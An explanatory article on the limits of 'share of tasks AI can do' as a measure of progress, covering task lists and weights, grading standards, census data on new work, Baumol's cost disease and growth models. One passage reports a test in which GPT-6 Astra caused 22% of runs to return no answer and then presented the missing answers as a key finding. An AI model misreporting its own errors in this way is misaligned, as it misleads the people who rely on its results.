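# Why economists doubt that the share of tasks AI can do measures its progress: new work and bottlenecks

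## How the share of tasks AI can do is measured

People often describe progress in artificial intelligence by how much human work it can now do. The usual unit is the task, a piece of work such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice. A job is a bundle of tasks. A task share is the fraction of tasks on a stated list that AI or machines can do, or already do. Economists count tasks because machines seldom take over a whole job at once, and AI forecasters have borrowed the unit from them. People who use this measure to track progress reason that AI is getting close to doing everything people now do for pay if the share climbs towards 100%.

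Anyone who measures the share of tasks AI can do has to choose which tasks to include, how much each one counts, and how to test whether AI can do it. Each choice can change the result a lot.

### The list and the weights

Most economists start from O\*NET, a US government database that covers about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each one requires, according to *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Economists have used it to estimate how many American workers have jobs that language models might heavily affect, and how much AI might add to growth. But its entries are broad. One task for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which seems hard to mark as done or not done. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list for AI research, with over sixty narrower tasks, such as monitoring a training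 run and catching problems as they emerge.

Others think a test should not try to cover the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that can put very capable models to profitable use. Their test covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores only 12% because the tasks are hard. The score does not measure the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

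A fixed list is a list of tasks that its makers draw up for one date and do not update as work changes. Comparing task shares over time is simplest on a fixed list, because changing the list can itself change the share.

Then come the weights. Take an invented law office with four tasks, two of which AI can do.

| Task | Hours a week | Wages | All costs | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine letters | 14 | $350 | $350 | Yes |
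| Scheduling | 10 | $250 | $250 | Yes |
| Reviewing contracts | 12 | $1,080 | $1,680 | No |
| Negotiating | 4 | $720 | $720 | No |
| **AI's share** | **60%** | **25%** | **20%** | **50% of tasks** |

The AI is the same in every column. It can do half the tasks, which take up 60% of the hours but only a quarter of the pay. The last dollar column adds $600 for a legal database that the contract reviewers use. It gives the cost share, which is the fraction of total spending on production that goes to a given set of tasks. Economists need the cost share to study growth, but headline figures are more often based on equal weights or hours.

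However tasks are weighted, the share AI can do doesn't show which parts of a job would go, so the same share could leave one job duller and another harder. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worked out what would remain of various occupations without the tasks it sees Claude performing. Travel agents would lose complex planning but keep ticket purchases and payment collection, while property managers would lose bookkeeping but keep contract negotiations.

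A task share is also easily confused with the capital share, which is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. In Jones and Tonetti's model (2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I*), β is the fraction of tasks that machines perform, while the capital share is the payment to capital divided by the value of output, or *rK/PY*. A task that passes to a machine permanently raises β. But if the machine then becomes very cheap, spending on that task can shrink, which reduces the capital share. Machines can therefore take over more tasks without a matching rise in their owners' share of income. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking the capital share of spending on AI research, which would complement counts of tasks.

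### When a task counts as done

The test for whether AI can do a task probably matters more than the weights given to tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in April that MIT researchers expect most AI models to manage 80% to 95% of text-based tasks at a "minimally sufficient" standard by 2029. They estimate that success rates rise by up to 11 percentage points a year. But they say widespread automation may still be some distance off where people cannot tolerate errors.

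For the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety took real paid projects from freelance platforms and tested whether AI agents could finish them to a professional standard. The best agent managed 2.5% at the launch in late 2025, and the figure was still under 5% by mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, though newer models have come out since. Part of the gap between 5% and 80% arises because a freelance project is longer than a typical text task and may involve video or design files. A good part arises because work that a client would accept and pay for must meet a higher standard than work that is just about good enough.

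In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on eleven tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked each result against a rubric, a checklist of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, discuss this result under the heading "A 65% score is still a failed task". Every one of those outputs would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

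In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style but still put so much information in a chart that it was hard to read. Both pieces of work would meet many of the items on a checklist, even though neither was fit to release.

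In November, Hong (2026) again tested six models, including newer ones, and still found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded against that standard. Its task share on Epoch AI's list is therefore 0% if a task has to be finished to count, and 65% if partial credit counts. Both figures are correct, but 0% leaves out the time an employee may save by starting from a decent draft, and 65% can be misread as two thirds of the work being done, when a person still has to find and fix every mistake. Hong and her co-authors also warn that the marks may come from the easier items on the rubric, so the last third of the work could take much longer than the first two thirds.

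Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October list because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. That makes sense for a test meant to show what models still get wrong, but it means the list lost a task just as AI learned to do it. On a fixed list, the number of finished tasks would have risen from zero to one.

### What AI can do, what people use it for, and what changes

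The measures described so far test what AI can do under test conditions. A task share may instead measure how much work people actually give to AI, and readers often take either kind of figure as evidence of an effect on output, wages or the pace of research. Ability, use and effect can differ. Chan and colleagues point out that most of the data on AI research are scores on tests of ability, which may not reflect how much automation is happening or its effects.

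The best-known recent figure measures AI use. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it published the figure to let outsiders see how far AI is building the next version of itself.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes Anthropic's method. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from them. It sorted these into a tree of 542 entries, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level of automation.

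The levels come from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The 26% figure covers work at level 4.

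If Anthropic had drawn the line at level 3, the figure would have been over 90%. At level 5 it would have been zero, because Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL, also reports. The position of the line may also partly explain why the figure rose so quickly. With so much work at level 3 or above, a moderate improvement across many tasks could move a large number of them over the line within a few months. The progress would be real, but it would look more sudden on the chart than it was.

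The ratings also deserve some caution. Epoch AI calls its own use of the scale "quite subjective", and Anthropic used its own model to rate work done by its own model. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor figures like this one. Still, somewhat generous ratings would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in half a year, unless the ratings also became more generous over that period.

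Counting hours gives a higher figure for the same company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees 6 to 1, which makes them about 86% of all hours. This does not contradict the 26%, because it covers the whole company and not only research, but someone who wanted a bigger number could easily choose it. An agent's hour is also not worth a person's hour. The paper finds that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents write.

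Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude produces a "large majority" of the code that goes into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company judged its research to be significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. The evaluation group METR tried to check the size of the speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence allowed several plausible readings. At Anthropic, then, AI takes part in over 90% of research work, leads about a quarter of it and supplies most of the code, but by the company's own August estimate, research was moving less than twice as fast as it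 would without AI.

### From a task share to growth

Economists have a standard method for estimating how AI's effects on individual tasks change total factor productivity (TFP), which is the whole economy's output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP rises when an economy produces more with the same workers and machines.

For small changes, the gain in TFP is roughly the cost share of the affected tasks multiplied by the average saving on them. In the invented law office, AI can do tasks that make up 20% of costs. If it makes them 30% cheaper, total costs fall by 6%, and the office can produce about 6% more for the same money. Using the tasks' 60% share of hours instead would wrongly triple the estimate to 18%.

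Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the rule to the United States in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His calculation runs as follows:

- **Exposure.** Tasks that AI could affect make up 19.9% of the economy, weighting them by value.
- **Profitability.** Firms would find it worthwhile to use AI on 23% of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two leaves 4.6% of the economy.
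- **Saving on labour.** Where firms do use AI, labour costs fall by 27%, the average from two early studies, one of writing tasks and one of customer support.
- **Saving on all costs.** Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the exposed work, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early studies dealt with tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he estimated a gain of less than 0.53% over the decade. He kept both figures when the journal *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025.

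The 23% looks like the least reliable part of the calculation. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a custom system before it saves anything. A general chatbot costs far less to deploy. *AI and Growth* (2024), by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, keeps the framework but questions the inputs. Jones and Tonetti note that its estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Acemoglu's.

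A tenfold disagreement can arise without any dispute about theory, because the estimate multiplies three inputs. If exposure were 44% instead of 20%, the profitable part 50% instead of 23%, and the total saving 32% instead of 14%, each input would have a little more than doubled, and the result would be 7% over the decade, or 0.7 points a year. These values are illustrative, not Aghion and Bunel's own. None of them seems absurd, and anyone who reran the exercise with the models of late 2026 would have good reason to raise at least some of the inputs. Both papers are best read as forecasts from 2024, based on what researchers had then measured with much weaker systems.

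Better inputs would not solve every problem with the calculation, because it starts from today's tasks and cost shares. Economies keep creating new tasks, so AI can do a growing share of a fixed list while people move on to work that isn't on it. The tasks left to people can also hold back total output, even when they are few.

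## New work and the changing list of tasks

The argument from new tasks is that any task share depends on a list of tasks, which goes out of date as economies add new ones. People do most of the new tasks, at least at first. Updating the list can therefore leave AI's share flat or lower it, even while AI gets better at the tasks on the old list.

Suppose AI can do 60 of the 100 tasks on a list, and the economy then adds 50 more. If AI can do 10 of the new tasks, it can do 70 out of 150, and its share drops from 60% to 47%. If it can do all 50, its share rises to 73%. The share falls if AI can do fewer than 30 of the 50, because it can then do a smaller fraction of the new tasks than of the old ones. AI can also improve while its share drops. If it learns 15 more of the original tasks and none of the new ones, its share of the old list rises from 60% to 75%, but its share of the updated list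 is 50%.

The example gives every task the same weight. Fifty new tasks that employ hardly anyone would barely change a share weighted by hours or wages. So the argument depends on how much work the new tasks involve, and on whether people or machines do it.

### Counting new job titles

Economists have very little direct data on new tasks, so they count new job titles instead. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, estimate that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index of occupations since 1940. The figure is 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. The paper studies where new work comes from and whether it makes up for work lost to machines. It does not assess task shares as a measure of AI, so what it implies for them is an inference.

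People describe their jobs on census forms in their own words, and Census Bureau coders match each description to one of roughly 35,000 titles in the index. When coders repeatedly see a title that doesn't match any in the index, they take it to managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions and excluded titles that only reworded existing ones. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because the index already had "software developer".

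The Bureau does not report how many people hold each title, so researchers estimate the number using a method from Jeffrey Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2011). They assume that the share of an occupation's workers who hold new titles equals the share of its titles that are new. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5% of its workers as doing new work. The 60% figure applies the same idea to all the titles added since 1940 in each broad group of occupations.

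A new job title doesn't always mean new work. The Census Bureau added "sommelier" in 2010, but restaurants had employed sommeliers long before that. There were so few that the census had counted them as restaurant servers. Autor and colleagues say that new work is often a specialism within an existing activity, or a niche that has grown, such as nail care. An AI that could already do a waiter's job could also do part of a sommelier's, so treating each new title as wholly new work exaggerates how much the list of tasks has changed.

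The Bureau also does not systematically remove obsolete titles, since someone may still occasionally report one. The index therefore shows which titles were added, but not how many old kinds of work disappeared. It could grow even if the number of kinds of paid work stayed the same.

Other errors lead to an undercount of new work. A secretary who moved from a typewriter to a spreadsheet took on new tasks without needing a new title. The index also adds new titles late. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in the 1910 census, but the index did not list "airplane designer" until its 1950 edition.

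### What workers' own descriptions show

In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) improved on the imputation by using workers' own job descriptions. They took the descriptions that about 18 million workers wrote on a large Census Bureau survey between 2011 and 2023, and matched each one to a title in the index. They found that 18.3% of workers held titles introduced since 1970, compared with 32.8% under the imputation method.

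Part of the gap arises because the researchers were deliberately cautious and counted weak matches to new titles as old work. But the imputation also assumes that a new title attracts all its workers at once, when this may take years. The error varies a lot between occupations. In sales, 45% of titles were new but only 7% of workers held them. In health services the imputation was too low, since 43% of titles were new but 54% of workers held them.

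The same correction would reduce the 60% figure to about a third, but it may not apply, because titles from the 1940s have had much longer to attract workers. The researchers could not check this with the direct method because the occupation codes had changed too much to match today's workers to titles introduced in 1970 or earlier.

Estimates for shorter periods disagree even more. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report figures from the data behind the 2024 paper, alongside Lin's older ones. The 2024 paper gives a direct count for the 1930s, and the 2026 paper gives one for the 1940s, based on a sample of workers followed from one census to the next. Each figure in the table is the share of work at the end of the period that was in job titles added during that period.

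| Titles added in | Imputed from the 2024 data (Esposito and Zhang) | Imputed by Lin | Counted directly (Autor and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 9.7% | – | 2.6% |
| 1940s | 26.7% | – | 4.9% |
| 1970s | – | 8.5% | – |
| 1980s | 3.8% | 8.2% | – |
| 1990s | 11.4% | 4.4% | – |
| 2000–2018 | 9.9% | – | – |

Esposito and Zhang point out that the 26.7% partly reflects a reorganisation of the index. Any titles added that way also raise the 60% figure. For the 1980s and 1990s combined, the two imputed series give similar totals, roughly 15% and 13%. They seem to contradict each other when each decade is taken separately, but the Bureau barely updated the index in 1990, so some titles from the 1980s may not have entered until 2000.

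The direct count is probably the best guide to the pace. A share of 18.3% over nearly five decades is a little under 4% per decade, and the 2026 paper finds about the same pace between 1930 and 1950. That is slow compared with recent progress in AI. If AI could do 60% of all work, and 4% of workers moved over the next ten years into new work that AI could not do at all, AI's share would fall only to about 58%. The share of Anthropic's research work led by Claude rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. So at its historical pace, new work is only a weak reason to doubt a comparison between this year and last year, though it is a strong reason to distrust a list of tasks from 1970.

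AI might speed up the creation of new work. Researchers cannot yet tell from the index, because the latest edition they used dates from 2018. Payroll data are newer but hard to interpret. Esposito and Zhang looked at jobs gained and lost at US workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026, and found no sign that industries more exposed to language models had lost more existing jobs or created more new ones. Their model predicts this result if AI spreads gradually, but they note that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. They also cite studies in which the number of new businesses rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can help with founding a company.

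People in new work also earn more. Autor and colleagues estimate the raw gap at 15.6 log points (for small differences, a log point is about 1%), mostly because new job titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Among similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium is 1.8 log points. It is 4.7 log points for titles introduced since 2000 and slightly negative for those from the 1970s. The researchers interpret the premium as pay for scarce expertise, which shrinks as more people acquire that expertise, though they cannot rule out that more able people choose new work. Weighting by wages instead of workers would increase new work's share only modestly, from 18% of workers to roughly 21% of pay, using the raw gap.

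### Who does the new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the two sides of this process displacement and reinstatement. Displacement happens when machines take over tasks that people used to do. Between 1920 and 1940, for instance, the US telephone company AT&T brought in mechanical switching city by city, and local employment of operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade. Reinstatement happens when new tasks appear in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning they give up less than machines would by doing them. These new tasks raise the demand for labour and labour's share of income.

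If machines do 40 of 100 tasks and then take over 10 more, their share rises to 50%. If the economy then adds 25 tasks that only people do, machines do 50 of 125 tasks, and their share falls back to 40%. A process like this might also help explain why capital's share of income can stay stable while automation continues.

Displacement and reinstatement need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both from industry data and found that, over the three decades before their paper, displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened. Together with slower productivity growth, these changes account for the slower growth of employment in those years.

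Patents show in more detail where new work comes from. In the 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued from 1920 to 2018 with occupations' job titles and task descriptions. They counted a patent as augmentation, meaning that it improves or extends what an occupation produces, if it resembled the occupation's job titles, and as automation if it resembled the task descriptions. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for workers such as nail technicians, while a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counts as automation for mail handlers. Some software patents count as augmentation for computer scientists and automation for billing clerks.

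Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained about 2% more new titles in a decade. Once the researchers allowed for augmentation, automation patents made no clear difference to new titles, but they did reduce employment. An occupation with 10% more exposure to automation had about 0.3% less employment growth per decade in 1940–1980, and about 0.5% less in 1980–2018. The estimate for 1940–1980 is so imprecise that the true effect could have been the same in both periods, although a simpler regression shows a clearer rise. The researchers consider their measures too new for firm conclusions about whether automation is accelerating.

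The patent results weaken the idea that automation itself creates work to replace what it takes over. New tasks seem to need a different kind of invention, or new demand. In the 2026 paper's example of new demand, the government financed large factories in some US counties during the Second World War. By 1950, the share of employment in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in comparable ones, with no such gap in 1940. Lower demand can have the opposite effect, and the 2024 paper finds that competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new job titles. If AI turns out to be mainly an automation technology, the list of tasks that people do may grow more slowly than in the past.

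The economist Daniel Susskind rejects the premise that new tasks go to people. Economists have long used the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that the amount of work is fixed. Susskind agrees that technology creates more work, but in remarks published by HRM Online, an Australian trade outlet, he says it is a mistake to assume that people will be best placed to do it. Satellite navigation makes human drivers better today, but once cars drive themselves, it will improve the machines instead.

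In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind argues that machines gradually take on more tasks, a process he calls "task encroachment", and that attempts to predict where they will stop have a poor record. Economists used to think that machines could do routine tasks, whose steps people can spell out, but not tasks that rely on tacit knowledge. Machines can now do some of those too. In a lecture at Gresham College, Susskind (2026) adds that many tasks that once seemed safe for displaced workers to move into turned out not to be.

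This objection is stronger for AI than for earlier machines. A mechanical telephone switch could not do whatever work the operators it replaced found next. A general AI model may be able to attempt a new task as soon as someone can describe it, which would bring the outcome closer to 73% than to 47% in the example above.

The historical record cannot refute Susskind, because it consists of what people wrote about their own jobs. A task that machines did from the start, such as checking every card payment for fraud within a second, would never appear in the index as human work. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may well create new tasks for machines, which their data cannot measure. The finding that people do the new work is therefore partly a result of how the data were collected.

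Still, Susskind does not expect people to run out of tasks, even if machines become better at all of them. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or settle 4 complaints, while a person can check 1 invoice or settle 2 complaints. In the time it takes to settle one complaint, the machine could check 25 invoices, but the person could check only half of one. As long as machine time is limited, it makes sense to leave the complaints to the person. Customers may also prefer a human. Chess is still popular, for example, although computers beat the best human players. And people may insist for moral reasons that a human makes certain decisions. Susskind warns that the argument from comparative advantage does not show how much work will be left for people, or whether it would pay enough to live on.

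If Susskind is right, the share of tasks AI can do could differ greatly from the share people use it for. Suppose AI can do 60 of 100 old tasks and already does them. It can also do all 50 of the added tasks, but people go on doing 40 of those themselves. The share based on ability would rise from 60% to 73%, while the share based on use would fall to 47%.

### New tasks or new procedures

Whether the list has grown depends on how one describes a task. Jones and Tonetti keep the number of tasks in their model fixed. They accept that nobody repaired computers or filled in spreadsheets a century ago, but treat many such changes as new procedures for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

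In the model, the output of a task is the sum of what each procedure produces:

*Y = a₁K₁ + a₂K₂ + … + b₁L₁ + b₂L₂ + …*

Each *K* is the amount of machinery in one procedure, each *L* is the amount of labour in another, and *a* and *b* are the output per unit of machinery and of labour. Firms use whichever procedure is cheapest, so inventing a better one has the same effect as making machines or people more productive at the original task.

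On a list like this, the 50 additions in the earlier example might all be new ways of doing the original 100 tasks. AI's share would stay at 60% until a machine procedure became the cheapest way to do another task. The share could not fall, because Jones and Tonetti also assume that a task never passes back from machines to people.

Many new job titles fit this description fairly well. A cybersecurity analyst protects a firm's records, which clerks once did with locks and filing cabinets. But if task descriptions are broad enough, almost any new work can count as an old task. "Treat the sick" covers both bandaging a wound and transplanting a heart, even though more bandaging can't replace a transplant. Broad tasks, including some in O\*NET, are also hard to mark as done or not done. A list of narrow tasks avoids that problem but goes out of date sooner.

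Jones and Tonetti chose a fixed list of tasks largely for simplicity. They also explored a version in which people invent new goods that require tasks nobody did before, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. They were also wary of simply adding tasks because every task in their model is essential, so a longer list could easily reduce total output.

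## Baumol's cost disease and the tasks left to people

Even if the list of tasks never changes, machines can do most of them while most spending goes to the tasks that people still do. The explanation starts with William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), in which he tried to explain why American cities kept running short of money and why the cost of education kept rising. He divided the economy into sectors, and later economists applied his reasoning to tasks.

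### Why slow-growing work gets dearer

In one of Baumol's two sectors, new machines and inventions steadily raise output per hour of labour, while in the other it stays the same. Manufacturers can keep cutting the hours of work that go into an air conditioner because buyers don't care how many it took. In teaching or live music, the labour is what the customer pays for. A half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labour, and critics and audiences would object to an attempt to use less.

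Wages rise in both sectors because schools have to compete with factories for staff. Suppose factory wages and productivity both grow by 2% a year. The labour cost of an air conditioner then stays the same. A lesson still takes as many hours to teach, so its labour cost rises by 2% a year, however well the school is run. Economists call this the cost disease.

The outcome depends on demand. If customers keep dividing their spending between the sectors as before, they buy less and less of the stagnant sector's output relative to the other's. Baumol's extreme example was the large country house, which had almost disappeared. But families kept paying for college, and cities for schools and police. If the two outputs stay in a fixed ratio, workers have to move into the stagnant sector, and growth slows because fewer people work where productivity is rising.

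The table shows this second case for an economy that starts with half its workers in each sector. Productivity in the fast-growing sector rises at a rate *r* of 2% a year. Baumol's formula for total growth in year *t* is then *r/(1 + e^(rt))*.

| Year | Cost of stagnant output, relative to the other sector's | Workers in the stagnant sector | Growth of total output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
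| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.00% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.54% | 1.46 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.24% | 1.76 |
| 200 | 54.6 | 98% | 0.04% | 1.96 |

Total output can at most double, because by then everyone would work in the stagnant sector, in jobs such as teaching or playing the horn. Baumol counts only labour costs, so the stagnant sector's share of spending equals its share of workers.

The weakest part of the argument is probably Baumol's claim that the nature of an activity largely determines how fast its productivity can grow. He put retailing in the stagnant group, but in Jones and Tonetti's data, total factor productivity in US retailing grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, faster than the 1.2% average for private business since 1950. Baumol allowed for exceptions. Recordings and broadcasts had made music far cheaper per listener, and he thought only a "complete revolution" in teaching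 could allow much larger classes. A good AI tutor might be that revolution, so a model of automation has to let tasks move out of the stagnant group.

### Complements and substitutes

How much spending shifts towards the stagnant tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Suppose the relative price halves:

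| σ | Relative quantity used | Relative spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Twice as much | Stays the same |
| 2 | Four times as much | Doubles |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, the tasks are complements and all are necessary, while above 1 they are substitutes. Baumol's case of constant spending corresponds to σ = 1, and his case of a fixed output ratio to σ = 0.

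When tasks are complements, progress on some of them raises total output by much less than one might expect. Suppose an economy produces one unit of every task, and machines then raise output of half the tasks tenfold. In the standard formula with σ = 0.5, total output rises by about 80%. Even unlimited output of those tasks would only double the total.

### How automated tasks can stay at a third of GDP

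Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper from 2017 that became a book chapter in 2019, combined Baumol's idea with a model of automation. Machines do a fraction β of all tasks and people do the rest, with σ below 1. One unit of capital produces one unit of an automated task, and one unit of labour produces one unit of any other task. Firms spread their capital evenly over the automated tasks and their workers evenly over the others. This gives:

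*capital share / labour share = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)*

*K/L* is capital per worker. In this model, the owners of capital receive all spending on automated tasks, so the capital share is also the automated tasks' share of GDP. That share rises with β. When σ is below 1, it falls as capital per worker grows and automated tasks get cheaper.

At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes *(β/(1−β))² ÷ (K/L)*. If machines do half the tasks and there are 2 units of capital per worker, the ratio is 1 to 2, so automated tasks make up one third of GDP. Raising β to 60% with the same capital would lift their share to 53%. If capital per worker also grew to 4.5, the share would return to a third. The same calculation for higher values of β gives:

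| Tasks automated (β) | Capital per worker that keeps automated tasks at a third of GDP | Output per worker (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 18 | 4 |
| 90% | 162 | 25 |
| 99% | 19,602 | 2,500 |

Machines can therefore go from doing half of all tasks to doing nine tenths without any change in how national income is split between capital and labor. But output per worker rises 25-fold in the process, so a stable capital share is not evidence that automation has little effect. The shift requires 81 times as much capital per worker, and at 2% growth a year, a 25-fold rise in output per worker would take about 160 years.

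Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy that starts with no automation. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction (the automation rate) of the tasks people still do. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but those tasks' share of GDP levels off at around a third. Workers end up earning about two thirds of all income from a shrinking share of tasks, and the economy settles into steady growth. At σ = 0.5, an automation rate of 1% a year would be enough for long-run growth of 2%.

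The figure of one third depends on the inputs. At σ = 0.5, the long-run capital share is the sum of the growth and depreciation rates, divided by the share of output that people invest. With 2% growth, 5% depreciation and 21% investment, the capital share is 7/21, or one third. With 14% investment, it would be one half.

The result also fails if automation is too fast. A footnote in the paper credits the economist Pascual Restrepo with showing that a high enough automation rate can push the capital share towards 100%. With 21% investment and the other inputs above, the threshold is 8% of the remaining tasks a year. Above that rate, investment can't supply machines fast enough to make the automated tasks cheap. This is a serious limitation in applying the simulation to AI, which might take over tasks faster than earlier machines did.

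Jones and Tonetti point out two other simplifications in the model. Automation follows a preset path, and neither people nor machines get better at individual tasks, so a tractor replaces a farm worker once and never improves. Aghion and colleagues thought it too extreme to treat automation as the only kind of technical progress. They also ran a version in which technology in general improved by 2% a year and automation moved at the pace that kept the capital share constant, and growth sped up instead of settling down. In later work that Jones and Tonetti describe, Benjamin Jones and X. Liu let machines improve at different rates on different tasks. They found that growth could be steady even with automation far from complete, because better machines lower the capital share while further automation raises it.

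### Automating research

Aghion and colleagues also applied the model to research, where machines and people carry out the tasks that produce new ideas. The number of new ideas also depends on the existing stock of ideas, *A*, raised to a power φ. Earlier ideas make new ones easier to find if φ is positive and harder to find if it is negative.

Suppose machines go from doing 50% of research tasks to 75% and stop there. With plenty of machines and σ = 0.5, the same researchers would produce new ideas four times as fast, because each remaining task would get twice as many people and only half as many tasks would limit the rest. This gain is large, but growth would not explode. As long as φ is below 1, growth eventually returns to its old long-run rate, because people still limit the research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices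 very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Continuing automation has a more lasting effect, because concentrating the same researchers on fewer and fewer tasks is like hiring more of them every year. At σ = 0.5, an automation rate of 1% a year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2% a year. If the actual number of researchers is constant and φ is zero, the stock of ideas can keep growing by 2% a year, whereas without automation its growth rate would fall toward zero.

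Full automation can make growth explode even with σ below 1. If machines do every task in producing goods, growth keeps speeding up as technology improves, though output is still finite at any given date. If machines do every research task and φ is positive, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, because more ideas raise output, which pays for more machines, which produce more ideas. In the simplest version of the equation, that takes *1/(φ × the initial growth rate)* years, which is 100 years if growth starts at 2% and φ is 0.5. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

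When σ equals 1, partial automation can be enough to keep growth accelerating. Suppose machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and φ is 0.5. Doubling the stock of ideas eventually quadruples output and the number of machines. The extra machines and ideas together raise the flow of new ideas about 2.8-fold. Since the flow grows by a larger factor than the stock, the growth rate keeps rising. The published proof of this case contained an error in its last step. In his corrected copy of the chapter, Charles Jones credits Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof.

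If σ were above 1, accumulating capital would be enough to make growth explode, even without automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to assume that σ is below 1. But if σ were only just below 1, the remaining tasks would hardly be a bottleneck in practice. With unlimited output of half the tasks, total output would still be finite, but it would rise more than 500,000-fold at σ = 0.95, compared with twofold at σ = 0.5.

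Full automation does not guarantee explosive growth either. Useful ideas may get harder to find, which Aghion and colleagues compare to a pond running out of fish, where a better fisherman is of limited help. Some essential tasks may also improve slowly whether people or machines do them. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved modestly and are approaching physical limits. Baumol's argument could therefore still apply after AI had taken over every task, because the bottleneck could be a task that AI does.

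### Two explanations of a stable capital share

Machines took over human tasks throughout the twentieth century, but the US capital share was fairly stable for most of that period and began to rise clearly only around 2000. If σ were 1, the capital share would equal the weighted share of automated tasks, so it should have risen throughout the century. Economists have two main explanations for why it didn't.

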